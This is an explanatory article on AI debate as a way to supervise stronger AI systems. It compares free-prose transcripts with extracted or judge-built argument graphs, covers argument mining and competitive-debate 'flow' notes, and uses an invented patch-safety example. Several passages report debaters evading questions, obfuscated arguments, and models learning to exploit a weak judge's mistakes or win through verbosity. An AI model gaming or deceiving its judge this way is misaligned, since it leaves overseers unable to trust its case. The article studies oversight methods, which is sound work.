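# Debate formats that combine free prose with an extracted or judge-built argument structure

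## Background: a debate as prose and as a graph

AI debate is a method of supervising AI systems that know more than whoever checks their work. Two systems argue for different answers to the same question, and a weaker judge, either a person or a smaller model, decides which made the better case. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a training method. Both debaters see the question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, before the judge picks a winner. Over many debates, each system learns to win more often.

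The hope behind debate is that a weak judge can recognise a flaw once somebody points it out, even if the judge would never have found it alone. Irving and colleagues expressed this as the claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie", and left it to experiments to test whether the claim holds in a given setting. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate follows one path through an enormous tree of possible points and counterpoints, without listing the merits of every destination, and ends at a small factual matter that the judge can assess.

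Irving and colleagues showed that, with perfect play, debate lets a judge limited to quick computations settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it runs. A judge who checks a single unopposed answer can settle only problems in the class NP. The best-known obstacle is the obfuscated argument, a long case with a flaw that the opponent cannot efficiently locate. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, overcome it for one class of problems by making a debater lose if small errors in the parts of her case could overturn the whole. Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the published papers support her claim, when fewer than half do. Bob can pick at random one of the papers she says support her and have at least a one in four chance of finding one that doesn't. If she says that 50 papers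 out of 99 support her, a single bad paper would overturn the claim, and Bob may object to the breakdown itself.

Experimental results have been more mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people judged debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about unfamiliar science and technology. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, but did not improve when a single adviser argued for one answer. Weaker language models acting as judges mostly showed no comparable gain, and in some settings they did worse. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found a benefit in three of five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge. The benefit appeared where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and where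 the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them as testimony.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model through debate on mathematics problems. Without a critic, the model learned to exploit its weaker judge's mistakes. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's best accuracy was about two percentage points higher. Drawing on learning theory, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) caution in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that adversarial debate is not always the best way to learn from a judge.

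Whether an AI system trained through debate can be trusted may depend heavily on the judge. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, outlines the argument a company might make for trusting an AI research agent trained this way. One of the argument's four key claims is that a system that does well in the debate game is mostly honest. That can hold only if judges can tell which side deserves to win, so what they are shown matters. The theory is of limited help here. *Debate is efficient with your time* analyzes how few bits of the debate a judge must inspect to decide correctly, and Li and colleagues let Alice provide her sub-claims already separated. But when debaters write in ordinary language, someone has to identify the claims in their paragraphs.

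### One debate in two forms

In an invented example, a program has been crashing on large inputs, an AI system has written a patch (a small change to the code), and a judge must decide whether the patch is safe to merge into the program that people use. Alice speaks first, saying, "The patch is safe to merge. It checks the length before copying, and the full test suite passes." Bob replies in the second speech, "The tests never use inputs over 64 KB, which is where users reported the crash. The sender also supplies the length being checked, so it can be false." Alice answers in the third, "I ran one 128 KB input by hand and it did not crash." Bob closes with the fourth, "One run is not enough testing, and Alice never answered my point about the length."

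Those four speeches, complete and in order, are the transcript. An argument graph holds the same debate as a set of claims, the nodes, joined by directed links. A link marks support when one claim gives a reason to accept another, and attack when it gives a reason to doubt it. With R for the claim under debate, the patch debate looks like this, each arrow pointing at the claim that the link bears on:

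```
R  The patch is safe to merge
├─◄ support ─ S1  It checks the length before copying
│   └─◄ attack ─ A2  The sender supplies that length; it can be false
└─◄ support ─ S2  The full test suite passes
    └─◄ attack ─ A1  The tests never use inputs over 64 KB,
        │            where users reported the crash
        └─◄ attack ─ D1  One 128 KB input, run by hand, did not crash
            └─◄ attack ─ A3  One run is not coverage
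```

*Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) formally defines this kind of graph as a finite set of arguments, a set of attack pairs, a separate set of support pairs, and a function that gives every argument a base score between 0 and 1. The base score is the argument's strength before counting its supporters and attackers. Here the support pairs are (S1, R) and (S2, R), and the attack pairs are (A2, S1), (A1, S2), (D1, A1) and (A3, D1). One can then apply a formula from the outermost claims upwards to compute a final strength for R.

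The graph differs from the speeches in small ways. Bob's complaint that Alice never answered him is about the debate, not the patch, so it has no node, and the graph reflects it only by having no arrow into A2. In A1, Bob accepts that the test suite passes but denies that this proves much. Because the graph's links run only between claims, his point has to appear as an attack on S2. Some systems reduce this problem by scoring each link separately from the claim it starts from. When Han and colleagues merged the two scores into one, their method's accuracy fell from 78.4% to 76.7%.

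### What each form leaves wanting

A judge who has only the transcript must keep track of which points have been answered. It is easy to see that Alice skipped A2 when the whole debate runs to a few sentences, but this gets harder in longer exchanges. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates they ran at OpenAI in 2019, in which people argued over physics puzzles in free text. Dishonest debaters ignored questions or pretended not to understand them, and judges struggled to track which objections had received an answer. Even capable judges who spent about an hour on a debate did not reliably get it right. Style can also sway judges when debates are in prose. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) gave 369 people debates about detective stories in which one side sometimes used jargon, padding, fallacies or a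 well-placed first impression. These devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, though the researchers had kept only manipulated debates that swayed at least one AI judge. Speaking order mattered more. People picked the real culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing him spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Kenton and colleagues saw critics in training grow long-winded and win almost every debate until a word limit was imposed.

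A fully formal graph, with a short sentence in each node and no prose behind it, has a different problem, which is that short sentences can be ambiguous. Barnes and colleagues ran into this when they tried stricter formats to prevent evasion. When arguments were limited to 250 characters, a dishonest debater could claim to have meant whatever suited the current stage of the dispute. S1 has this weakness. "It checks the length" might refer to the length that the sender declares or to the number of bytes that actually arrive, and A2 defeats S1 on the first reading but is irrelevant on the second. Surrounding prose would normally settle which one Alice meant. Barnes and colleagues added cross-examination for this purpose, which let a debater question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate and quote the answer. A formal graph also needs base scores, which somebody has to choose.

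No direct comparison has shown that either prose or a graph is better for the judge. The closest is by Han and colleagues, on 2,186 yes-or-no questions about real debates and discussions, such as whether the petitioner won a case in the US Supreme Court. A language model wrote arguments from the speakers' points of view. A judging model then received either the arguments as text, or the same arguments with their links, their scores and a first guess from a second model. With one layer of arguments, the judge scored 75.1% with text and 74.8% with the graph; with two layers, it scored 73.9% and 75.1%. A fixed formula applied to the two-layer graph reached 78.4%, but it started from the second model's guess, which scored 77.0% by itself. From a neutral starting value, the formula scored 74.8%, about the same as a model that read the original debate (74.4%). The questions are also about who won,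 which is a poor guide to who was right. On this evidence, a graph makes little difference to a judge's accuracy, so the case for using one has to rest on other grounds, chiefly that judges have trouble keeping track of the arguments.

### Four makers of the structure

The formats in between keep the prose and put a graph beside it. What separates them is who makes the graph, and when.

The graph can be built after the last speech, when an extractor, either a person or a model, turns the finished transcript into claims and links. Doing this automatically is called argument mining. Bhargava, Tonelli and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Structure Prediction in Online Conversations*, split the work into marking out argument units, which are stretches of text that each count as a single claim or reason, and deciding which units support or attack which. They found the second task much harder. They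 copy units word for word from the conversation, which makes it easy to attach a source link, a pointer from the node back to the words it came from. According to Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, teams of language models can now do the whole job, from plain text to formal model. Debaters in this format write as they please, so in the patch debate the extractor has to notice that Bob's remark about the sender belongs with S1 and has nothing to do with the tests.

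A recorder does similar work while the debate is still running, so the graph can influence what the debaters say next. In *Where Reasoning Diverges* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2026), several copies of a model each write a solution freely. An extractor turns each solution into an ordered list of claims, and the copies then argue only about the steps leading to the first claim on which they conflict. The copies seek a joint answer without an outside judge, so the system is related to AI debate but is not an instance of it. *Guided Sensemaking* (2026) describes a recorder for discussions among people, a "curator" program that merges overlapping claims into a shared graph and keeps links to the original posts. In the patch debate, a recorder could have shown Alice before she gave the third speech that A1 and A2 were both open, and she might then have answered both.

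Competitive debaters and their judges have long recorded the structure of a debate by hand, in notes called the flow. They give each speech a column and write each answer beside the argument it answers. The National Speech & Debate Association's *Big Questions Judge Training* tells judges to leave a space next to an argument that the other side has dropped, or failed to answer. If the speaker extends the argument by taking it up again in a later speech, the judge draws an arrow across to the new column. Bob's A2 would have such a space beside it in the column for the third speech, where Alice replied only to A1. AI judges and AI debaters have versions of the flow too. The instructions for AI judges in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) require them to follow each clash through the debate and note dropped arguments. *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs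 Better Debaters* (2025) gives a debater its own flow as a tree that marks every claim as "proposed" or "attacked", and the debater uses it to choose what to say next.

In the remaining format, the debaters supply the structure as they write. They enter each point as a typed claim node, which is a claim with an identifier, a declared label such as assumption, evidence or objection, and links to other claims. Below each claim, they argue for it in prose. The rules that Barnes and colleagues settled on in 2019 were an early and much terser format of this kind. Each argument had two to four claims, objections could target particular claims or the whole argument, and debaters could refer to an earlier passage by number, as in "(3)". *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) uses a wider set of types, including one for uncertainties, which are open questions that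 an agent recognises but cannot yet answer. When a dispute ends without a verdict, the agent must enter it as an uncertainty so that it stays on record. In the patch debate, Bob would file A2 himself as an objection to S1, with a paragraph below it on how a sender might falsify the length. No extractor would have to infer which claim A2 targets, but Bob would choose the label and target himself, and he wants to win.

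## The case for extracting the structure after the debate

Extraction after the last speech takes that choice away from Bob. He and Alice argue in ordinary prose, and an extractor with no stake in the result works out which claim each sentence bears on. Neither debater has to learn a notation or divide its effort between making a good argument and attaching it to the right claim. This may matter a lot for AI debaters, because language models learned to argue from human prose. If they argue less well in a notation, they will point out fewer flaws to the judge.

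In mathematics, for comparison, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport proposed writing proofs as a strict hierarchy of lemmas, partly because the format helps to expose errors. Corneli, Martin and colleagues (2018) report in *Argumentation theory for mathematical argument* that a referee who read one of these proofs found the style "very tedious" and suggested an informal sketch of the crucial ideas instead. They add that mathematicians do not usually build proofs as strict hierarchies, and their own method lets people write as they normally do and then analyses the result. One referee's complaint is weak evidence, and Lamport may well be right about errors, but a debate judge also has to read the arguments and might find a strict structure tedious for the same reason.

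Since the extractor needs only text, it also works on past debates that nobody planned to graph. Cakar and Kristensson (2026), in *The Argument is the Explanation*, built a system that turns risk assessments written by AI agents into argument graphs, then ran it on the transcript of the first 2008 presidential debate between Barack Obama and John McCain. The risk assessments, in which the agents mostly built on each other's work, had about one attack for every twelve supports, while the debate had about one for every four. One would expect a higher proportion of attacks in a debate between opponents, but this does not show that the individual links are right.

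Extraction also leaves the transcript intact, so nobody has to repeat the debate if a better extractor appears or an auditor wants a different kind of graph. Bhargava and colleagues published code that they used to convert other researchers' richer annotations of conversations into plain support-and-attack graphs. They also removed the randomness from their language models' output, so the same transcript should give the same graph each time. An auditor could run two extractors over one debate and read closely only where their graphs differ.

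One can also add to the graph later. Cakar and Kristensson entered a list of known facts as extra nodes and had their system report every claim that a fact attacked. It found the contradictions, but the test was easy because they had picked the facts to contradict particular statements in the document.

### From text to graph in four steps

Argument mining traditionally works in four stages. *ArgBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models on argumentation tasks, calls them unit segmentation, unit classification, relation detection and relation identification. An extractor divides the text into units, discards those that are not argument, finds which of the remaining units are related, and labels each relation as support or attack.

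The patch debate is mostly easy to divide into units, because Alice and Bob tend to make one point per clause. Alice's first speech yields three: the patch is safe, it checks the length, and the test suite passes. Bob's remark that "the sender also supplies the length being checked, so it can be false" is harder to divide. It could be one unit, as in the graph in the previous section, or two, with the first half as a reason for the second. Neither reading is wrong, but extractors that choose differently will produce graphs whose nodes do not match.

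The extractor then discards any text that isn't part of an argument. This removes Bob's complaint that Alice never answered him, although a judge who cares about dropped arguments might want it back. Many systems also label the remaining text, typically as claims and premises. Cakar and Kristensson skip the labels because their graph treats both the same way.

The extractor has to find the links among the seven remaining units. If a link can run only from a later unit to an earlier one, a rule that Bhargava and colleagues adopt, there are 21 candidate pairs. The graph of the patch debate has six links, so the extractor should leave the other 15 pairs unlinked. The number of candidates grows roughly with the square of the number of units, and a debate with 100 units has 4,950. Cakar and Kristensson therefore let users restrict the comparison to units in nearby sections. This makes sense for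 a report, where the last paragraph seldom bears on the first. In a debate, it could lose the link between an early objection and a late reply, which is often the link the judge most needs.

The remaining decision, whether one unit supports or attacks the other, is the easiest. The models that Bhargava and colleagues tested labelled supports almost perfectly and attacks fairly well when they had paired the two units correctly.

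Relation-based mining combines the last two steps. The extractor takes two units in a fixed order, together with the surrounding text, and gives one of three answers. With *s* for the source unit, *t* for its possible target and *C* for the context, it computes a function

Φ(*s*, *t*, *C*) ∈ {support, attack, none}.

In the patch debate, Φ(A2, S1) should be "attack", because Bob's point about the sender counts against Alice's point about the length check. Φ(S1, A2) should be "none", because Alice was not replying to Bob when she made her point, and Φ(A2, S2) should be "none", because the sender has nothing to do with the test suite. The order matters because an unordered pair has five possible answers: either unit might support the other, either might attack the other, or there might be no link. Cakar and Kristensson point out that asking about each direction separately leaves only three.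 Asking this way also doubles the number of questions, to 42 in this example.

An extractor can take these steps one at a time or all at once. *Designing and Analysing Argument Mining Pipelines* (Bhargava, Tonelli and Martín-Rodilla, 2026) reviews the field and describes the trade-off. A pipeline passes each step's result to the next, so a person can inspect the list of units before any linking starts, or replace one weak component and keep the rest. But the steps need separate training and engineering, and a unit missed at the start can't be linked later. A single-step extractor produces the whole graph directly from the text. It can use information about the links to decide where the units begin and end, but it is harder to tell where a mistake came from.

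For conversations, the single-step design has done better in recent studies. When Bhargava and colleagues prompted the same language models both ways, the two designs found units about equally well, but the single-step version linked them better. *Parsing Graphical Summaries from Argumentative Dialogues* (Clayton, Damonte and Gaizauskas, 2024) found that one model trained to produce a whole graph beat a pipeline of two separately trained models on every measure used. An auditor loses the intermediate results but can still check the finished graph against the transcript if each node links to its source.

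### What dialogue adds

The single author of an essay can mark the links between points with words such as "because" and finish each thought before starting the next. In a dialogue, the meaning of a sentence can depend largely on what somebody else has just said. Bhargava and colleagues give an example from Reddit, where "You are wrong" attacks the earlier remark "he's killing it". The two sentences have no words in common, and "You are wrong" makes no specific claim until the reader knows what it answers.

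Corneli and colleagues show the problem with two short conversations. In the first, a speaker asserts A, the listener asks "Why?", and the speaker replies with another statement, A′. A′ becomes a reason for A because it answers the question, even if nothing in its wording marks it as a reason. In the second, the listener just replies "No" to A, and thereby claims that A is false, although the transcript doesn't contain those words.

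Inference Anchoring Theory, introduced by Chris Reed and Katarzyna Budzynska in 2010, handles such cases by separating three things that can blur together in an essay. The locution is what the speaker uttered. The illocutionary act is what the speaker was doing by uttering it, such as asserting, questioning or agreeing. The proposition is the content put forward, written so that it makes sense out of context. One proposition can support another (inference), attack it (conflict) or restate it (rephrase). The theory also records the transitions from one locution to the next and attaches acts such as arguing and disagreeing to those transitions.

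Here is how an analyst might treat one clause from Alice's first speech in the patch debate and Bob's reply to it in the second:

| What was uttered | Act performed | Proposition or relation |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: "It checks the length before copying" | Asserting | The patch checks the length declared by the sender before it copies the input |
| Bob: "The sender also supplies the length being checked" | Asserting | The sender supplies the length that the patch checks |
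| Bob: "so it can be false" | Asserting | The length that the patch checks can be false |
| The step between Bob's two clauses | Arguing | Inference: his first proposition supports his second |
| The step from Alice's clause to Bob's conclusion | Disagreeing | Conflict: his conclusion attacks her proposition |

To write the stand-alone proposition in the last column, the analyst has to decide which length Alice meant, which copying out her words would not require. Bob's reply is the best evidence here of how the debaters understood her. If the analyst guesses wrong, the graph will attribute to Alice something she did not mean. "Conflict" is a slightly imprecise label for the last row, as it is for Bob's attack on S2, because both propositions can be true.

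The middle column matters because similar words can serve different purposes. If Bob had asked "Who supplies the length?" because he wanted to know, he would have been questioning, and Alice would owe him an answer. If he had asked it rhetorically, the same sentence would have expressed his objection. If he had begun with "Yes, the tests pass", he would have been agreeing with S2, which would then need no further argument. A graph of only supports and attacks can't represent a question or a concession, so an extractor that goes straight from text to links loses them.

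Corneli and colleagues note that Botting objected to the theory in 2015, calling it a conceptual mistake to attach arguments to the transitions between utterances. Budzynska and Reed had defended that choice in 2011 on the ground that a speaker can assert something in a single sentence, but arguing happens at a higher level of the text, where one statement serves as a reason for another. The dispute matters little to someone who only wants the graph, because the same two propositions end up joined by the same link either way.

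### *Question Time* and the DialAM-2024 shared task

Training a model to do this kind of analysis requires conversations that people have already analysed. *QT30* (Hautli-Janisz, Kikteva and colleagues, 2022) was the largest such collection when it appeared. It applies Inference Anchoring Theory to 30 episodes from 2020 and 2021 of the BBC programme *Question Time*, in which members of the public put questions to a panel of politicians and other public figures. The collection covers more than 29 hours of talk by over 400 speakers, with 19,842 utterances and about 280,000 words.

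Making these graphs by hand took a lot of labour. More than 60 students took a 15-hour course, and the researchers kept the best 38 as annotators. They cut each transcript of about 10,000 words into excerpts of 150 to 250 words, short enough for one analyst to take in. The analyst marked out the utterances, wrote the propositions and added the links and acts, then discussed the result with a second analyst. Links between excerpts were identified in a separate pass. They made up fewer than one in ten of all links, but the researchers considered these references back to earlier points important to the structure of a debate. Each episode's graph has 500 to 1,000 propositions. Even so, two annotators given the same excerpt agreed only moderately, scoring 0.56 on a measure that combines units, links and acts.

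The *Question Time* collection has few examples of one speaker attacking what another has said. AI debates depend on such attacks, so this is a gap in the collection as practice material for extracting their structure. Of its 10,818 relations between propositions, 5,205 are inferences, 4,637 are rephrases and only 976, or 9%, are conflicts. In 636 of the conflicts, a speaker sets two of his or her own statements against each other, as when the journalist Mehdi Hasan reported official guidance that people could safely be sent back to Kabul and called it absurd. That leaves 340 conflicts between different speakers.

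QT30 supplied the data for DialAM-2024, the first shared task on mining arguments from dialogue. In a shared task, research teams compete on the same problem with the same data. The organisers gave the teams utterances and propositions that annotators had already segmented. The teams had to find the relations between propositions and then the acts that connected these to the speakers' utterances.

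Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *KNOWCOMP POKEMON Team at DialAM-2024*, came first on one of the task's two measures for relations. Their system first predicted whether two propositions were linked, then what kind of link it was. In their own tests, they compared this with a model that chose among inference, conflict, rephrase and no relation in one step. Splitting the question raised one relation score from 0.05 to 0.31 and lowered the other from 0.49 to 0.36, so the advantage of single-step extraction does not hold for every model and every part of the job. The winning score for relations was only 0.31 out of 1. Scores for the acts were higher, at 0.59 for the submitted system and over 0.87 for later versions the team tried after the organisers released the test data. Most of these systems used language models that are tiny by current standards, so the results are now mainly of historical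 interest, though they already suggested that linking propositions was the hard part.

### What the best scores measure

The highest published scores make extraction look nearly solved. Cakar and Kristensson report macro F1 scores of 94.44 out of 100 on a standard collection of persuasive student essays and 81 out of 100 on a collection of short argumentative texts. F1 combines precision, the share of a system's answers that are correct, with recall, the share of the correct answers that it finds. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of all the categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one.

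The 94.44 is only for marking out units, which did not require telling claims from premises or finding links. Cakar and Kristensson fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, on the standard training essays and tested it on the standard held-out ones. The system labelled each word as beginning, continuing or ending a unit, or as lying outside one. Its score is 5.7 points better than the best earlier result on the same split. However, the score is calculated word by word, so a unit with one wrong word at the edge still counts as mostly correct. When a unit counted only if both of its boundaries were exactly right, the score was 86.97.

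The 0.81 comes from the later steps, tested on a different set of about 290 texts, each on a single question. The system received units that human annotators had marked out and had to determine whether one supported the other, attacked it or did neither. Because most pairs in a real text have no link, the researchers included only a sample of the unlinked pairs, so that these made up half of the test pairs. In the patch debate 15 of the 21 candidate pairs are unlinked, and in a longer debate the share would be much higher. A small tendency to see links that do not exist would therefore hurt an extractor's results less in this test than on a full transcript.

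The two numbers show that a system can find units in clear prose very reliably and can judge a pair well when given the right units. Neither measures the accuracy of a graph built from raw text, and neither comes from dialogue, where scores fall much further. A model with about 500 million parameters scored 0.79 on the pairs, nearly as well as GPT-4.1. It is small enough to run on ordinary hardware, so an auditor can extract the structure of the same debate many times.

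Debate can itself help with the linking. In *From Argument Components to Graphs*, Baba and Chudziak (2026) had language models argue over pairs of units from the student essays. A manager model first estimates how likely one unit is to support the other, attack it or do neither. Two debaters are randomly assigned the two most likely answers and argue for them over two rounds. A debater assigned "none" must argue that the units are unconnected. A stronger model judges the debate and is told to penalise leaps that the text does not justify, and to answer "none" when neither side has grounded its case.

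Debating all 2,407 test pairs produced almost no net gain. The judge corrected 249 of the manager's wrong answers but overturned 236 correct ones, and the macro F1 of 0.561 was below the 0.578 of the best single model without debate. Baba and Chudziak found that the manager was usually right when it was confident, and that a debater could then mislead the judge with a plausible case for the wrong answer. Debate helped when they limited it to the 332 pairs (14%) on which the manager was at most 70% confident. The judge then corrected 84 wrong answers and overturned 48 correct ones, and macro F1 rose to 0.585.

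The gain over the best single model is small, and Baba and Chudziak did not test whether it was due to chance. They also chose the 70% threshold after trying several on the same test pairs, which biases the result upward, and only 42 of those pairs were attacks. The record of the debate may be more useful than this gain. Each disputed link comes with a short written exchange about why it should or should not exist, which an auditor can read along with the label. Baba and Chudziak did not evaluate whether people find these exchanges helpful.

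Their scores are also a useful check on the 0.81. Both experiments supplied the units and asked for the same three answers, but Baba and Chudziak used models without special training, tested them on longer essays, and took every pair from within a single paragraph, with about two thirds of the pairs unlinked. It is impossible to say how much each difference contributed, but together they lowered the score by more than 0.2, even though both experiments used essays rather than dialogue.

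### Merging repeated points

Even when every link in a graph is correct, the graph can be hard to use because people repeat themselves. In QT30, rephrases are almost as common as inferences, and speakers were restating their own material in 3,557 of the 4,637 rephrases. Bhargava and colleagues left rephrases out when they converted the collection to supports and attacks. An extractor that leaves them out will create a new node each time a point is repeated. The judge then has more to read, and if a formula scores the finished graph, a debater may score higher just by repeating a point.

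Argument summary graphs address this by putting summaries in the nodes in place of the speakers' own words. In the 2024 version by Clayton, Damonte and Gaizauskas, the root is the topic, and each comment becomes one short sentence linked to whatever it supports or attacks. In one example, the topic is whether housewives should be paid for their work. A long comment about stereotypes and the role of the home-keeper becomes "Paying housewives reduces social mobility", which attacks the proposal. Another comment attacks that summary on the ground that a wage would improve women's financial freedom.

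This version shortens comments without combining them. Clayton (2026), in *Graphical Summarisation of Argumentative Text*, gives a broader definition that lets one node stand for several comments, and argues that a system must recognise repetition to produce concise output. In the patch debate, if Bob had returned to the missing large-input tests in his closing speech, both passages would belong to A1, which would need a source link to each.

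Merging makes extraction harder to audit. When a node holds a speaker's exact words, anybody can search for them in the transcript. A summary may shift the meaning slightly, and a merged summary may treat two points as one when the second corrected the first. Suppose Bob had said in his closing speech that the tests never use inputs over 32 KB. An extractor might merge this into A1 as a repetition, and the judge would never learn that he had changed his figure. The 2024 system limits the risk by listing each summary under the number of the comment it came from, so readers can compare the two.

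The task is also simpler than extracting the structure of a real debate. Clayton and colleagues trained and tested their models on 590 discussions from Debatabase, a curated website of arguments for and against various proposals, where the comments already form a tree. All of the models did worse when the tree had two levels instead of one, and the patch debate has four levels below its root claim. Each comment also had to take one side and attach to one parent. Bob's first speech attacks S1 and S2 separately, so it could not be a single node with one parent. An extractor would have to split the speeches into units before merging the points that recur.

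## The case for a judge who builds the structure: the flow in competitive debate

In competitive debate, the judge records the arguments by hand instead of using an extractor. These notes, called the flow, place each answer beside the argument it addresses, and the judge decides the winner from them. The hardest part of extraction was working out which points bear on which. Debaters do most of this aloud, because a debater who wants credit for an answer says which argument it addresses, so the judge only has to find that argument on the page.

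Another advantage of the flow is that the judge who decides the debate also builds the structure. A judge given a finished graph must either trust whoever made it or read the transcript to check it. A judge who keeps the flow has already followed every speech and knows which passages were hard to place. The flow also helps the judge avoid relying on general impressions. In the debates that Barnes and colleagues ran, judges lost track of which objections had been answered. On a flow, an unanswered objection has an empty space beside it, however confident the other side's closing speech was.

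Early contest debates had no such record, and the two sides often argued past each other. Jacobs (2020), in *Recovery and Reconstruction of Principles of Academic Debate as Dialectical Model*, cites a textbook author who complained in 1910 that one side hardly ever attacked the proposition the other was defending. Another, in 1944, compared such debates to "two parallel lines that meet only at infinity". By the 1970s debaters and judges were using flowsheets, and every speech after the first consisted mostly of answers to earlier ones. Coaches had been demanding more direct disagreement for decades, so the flow was probably only part of the reason for the change.

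### The eight speeches

In American policy debate, two teams of two argue over a resolution that calls for a change in public policy. The affirmative team proposes a plan to carry out the change, and the negative team opposes it. Each debater gives one constructive speech, which builds the team's arguments, and later a shorter rebuttal. Constructives last eight minutes in high school and nine in college, and rebuttals last four, according to *The Code of the Debater* (Snider, 2008). *DEBATE 101* (Smelko and Smelko, 2013) lists five minutes for rebuttals. After each constructive, an opponent questions the speaker for three minutes.

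The affirmative speaks first, and the teams alternate through the four constructives. The negative then opens the rebuttals, which gives it two speeches in a row, and the affirmative speaks last. Debaters may raise new issues only in the constructives, though in the rebuttals they may read new evidence for positions they have already taken. Without the limit on new issues, the last speaker could win with an argument that the other team had no chance to answer.

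### How to keep a flow

Snider tells debaters to use a separate sheet for each major issue, such as the case for the plan or a harm the plan might cause. They divide each sheet into seven columns for the eight speeches, with the two consecutive negative speeches sharing a column. They leave generous gaps between arguments because one argument may draw several replies.

Speakers help the judge by announcing at the start which issues they will cover and in what order, and then by signposting, or naming each argument as they reach it. Snider suggests introducing the steps of a reply with "They say", "We disagree", "Because" and "Therefore". In the patch debate, Bob might say, "They say, first, that the patch checks the length. We disagree, because the sender supplies that length and can falsify it. Therefore the check won't stop an oversized input." The judge can tell from his opening words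 where to write, and from his last sentence why the point matters. Smelko and Smelko teach a longer version in which the speaker also says how many responses are coming. They expect a complete argument to have a claim, a warrant (the reason offered for the claim), and proof, often a quotation that debaters call a card. An opponent can attack any of these.

Speakers also number or letter their arguments. Snider recommends numbers for independent reasons and letters for the steps of a single chain of reasoning. An opponent must answer every numbered reason but can defeat a lettered chain by refuting one step. A graph with only support and attack links does not record this difference. In the graph of the patch debate, S1 and S2 each support the claim that the patch is safe, but a reader cannot tell whether Alice needs both or only one of them.

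People speak faster than they can write by hand, so debaters and judges take notes in shorthand. In one of Snider's examples, a speaker argues that new mandatory minimum sentences would show criminals that they will go to prison if caught, "and so they will think twice about committing more crimes". The note reads "↑ MM → percep of crims = ↓ Cr". It keeps the claim but replaces the warrant, that criminals will think twice, with an equals sign. A judge who heard the speech can fill in the missing reasoning, but someone who reads the flow a month later may not be able to, so a handwritten flow is a poor record for an auditor. An AI judge could write longer notes and link each one to its source.

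The patch debate has four speeches and fits on a single sheet:

| 1. Alice | 2. Bob | 3. Alice | 4. Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It checks the length before copying (S1) | The sender supplies that length; it can be false (A2) | (no answer) | → Alice never answered this |
| 2. The full test suite passes (S2) | The tests never use inputs over 64 KB, where users reported the crash (A1) | One 128 KB input, run by hand, did not crash (D1) | One run is not enough testing (A3) |

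Each row is an exchange about one point, and the arrow marks Bob's extension. His complaint about Alice's silence had no node in the argument graph, but it has an obvious place here.

### What silence concedes

Jacobs takes his statement of the dropped-argument convention from R. E. Edwards's 2008 guide to competitive debate. Under this convention, the judge assumes that a team's argument is true until the other team answers it. A team that doesn't answer has dropped the argument and so granted it.

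The team grants the argument only as the speaker made it. By saying nothing about A2, Alice grants that the sender supplies the length and that the length can be false. She does not grant that a false length would crash the program, because Bob never said so, nor does she grant that the patch is unsafe. The concession also applies only within this debate. Jacobs cites an old instruction to judges to decide on the merits of the debate and disregard the merits of the question. A judge who believes that senders always report the correct length must still treat A2 as true.

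An argument counts as dropped only if the other side had a chance to answer it. Bob first says in the final speech that one run is not enough. Alice has no speech left, so she has not dropped A3. The judge may consider Bob's point because it directly answers something new in Alice's third speech, but has to decide how good it is. If Bob instead used the final speech to make a new claim, such as that the patch slows the program down, the judge should ignore it.

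Even a weak objection needs a reply, though Jacobs allows the reply to be only that the objection is inadequate on its face. Alice might have kept the top row in dispute with one sentence, such as "Bob gives no reason to think that any sender would lie."

A side benefits from its opponent's drop only if it extends its own argument. Bob's closing speech barely does this. He reminds the judge that Alice never answered, but does not repeat his reason or explain what would happen if the length were false. A better extension would say that an oversized input with a false length gets past the check, so the crash the patch was meant to fix could still occur. Jacobs says that a request to extend an argument is often just a reminder to the judge, but he expects good debaters to add evidence and analysis as they go.

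If Bob had also forgotten about A2, it would have been a double drop, an argument that one side failed to answer and the other failed to extend. Jacobs finds no clear answer in the textbooks on whether such an argument still counts. Under the rule in Snider's glossary, a dropped argument goes to the side whose speech last discussed it in some detail. That would favour Bob, but the entry does not mention double drops. A designer of AI debates would have to choose a rule, because an AI judge with a complete transcript will find double drops that a human judge would have forgotten.

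Snider says that a dropped point is not an automatic reason to vote against a team, because its effect depends on how important the point was. There is a separate dispute about whether judges who want the truth should treat silence as a concession at all, but debate theorists offer an explanation for the convention.

### Six obligations

Textbooks usually present the rules of debate as a way to train students. Jacobs, a communication scholar at the University of Illinois, argues that they describe what reasonable argument requires in general. He starts from a difficulty that any judge of AI debate will recognise. Theories of argument usually advise people to accept a claim if there are good arguments for it, but it is often very hard to tell whether an argument is good. One can ask instead whether the claim has been through a good test. The claims that most deserve belief are then those that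 have survived the most determined objections. From more than a century of textbooks and practice, he reconstructs six obligations that make a debate a test of this kind:

1. Self-administration: debaters hold themselves and each other to the rules.
2. Prima facie adequacy: whatever a debater says must look acceptable on its face, so that it would stand if nobody objected.
3. Clash: debaters must challenge whatever they find unacceptable.
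4. Burden of proof: a debater who challenges something that currently stands must give an argument against it.
5. Burden of rebuttal, also called the burden of rejoinder: debaters must answer every adequate challenge with enough argument to restore the point.
6. Burden of extension: debaters must keep advancing their arguments if they want them to keep standing.

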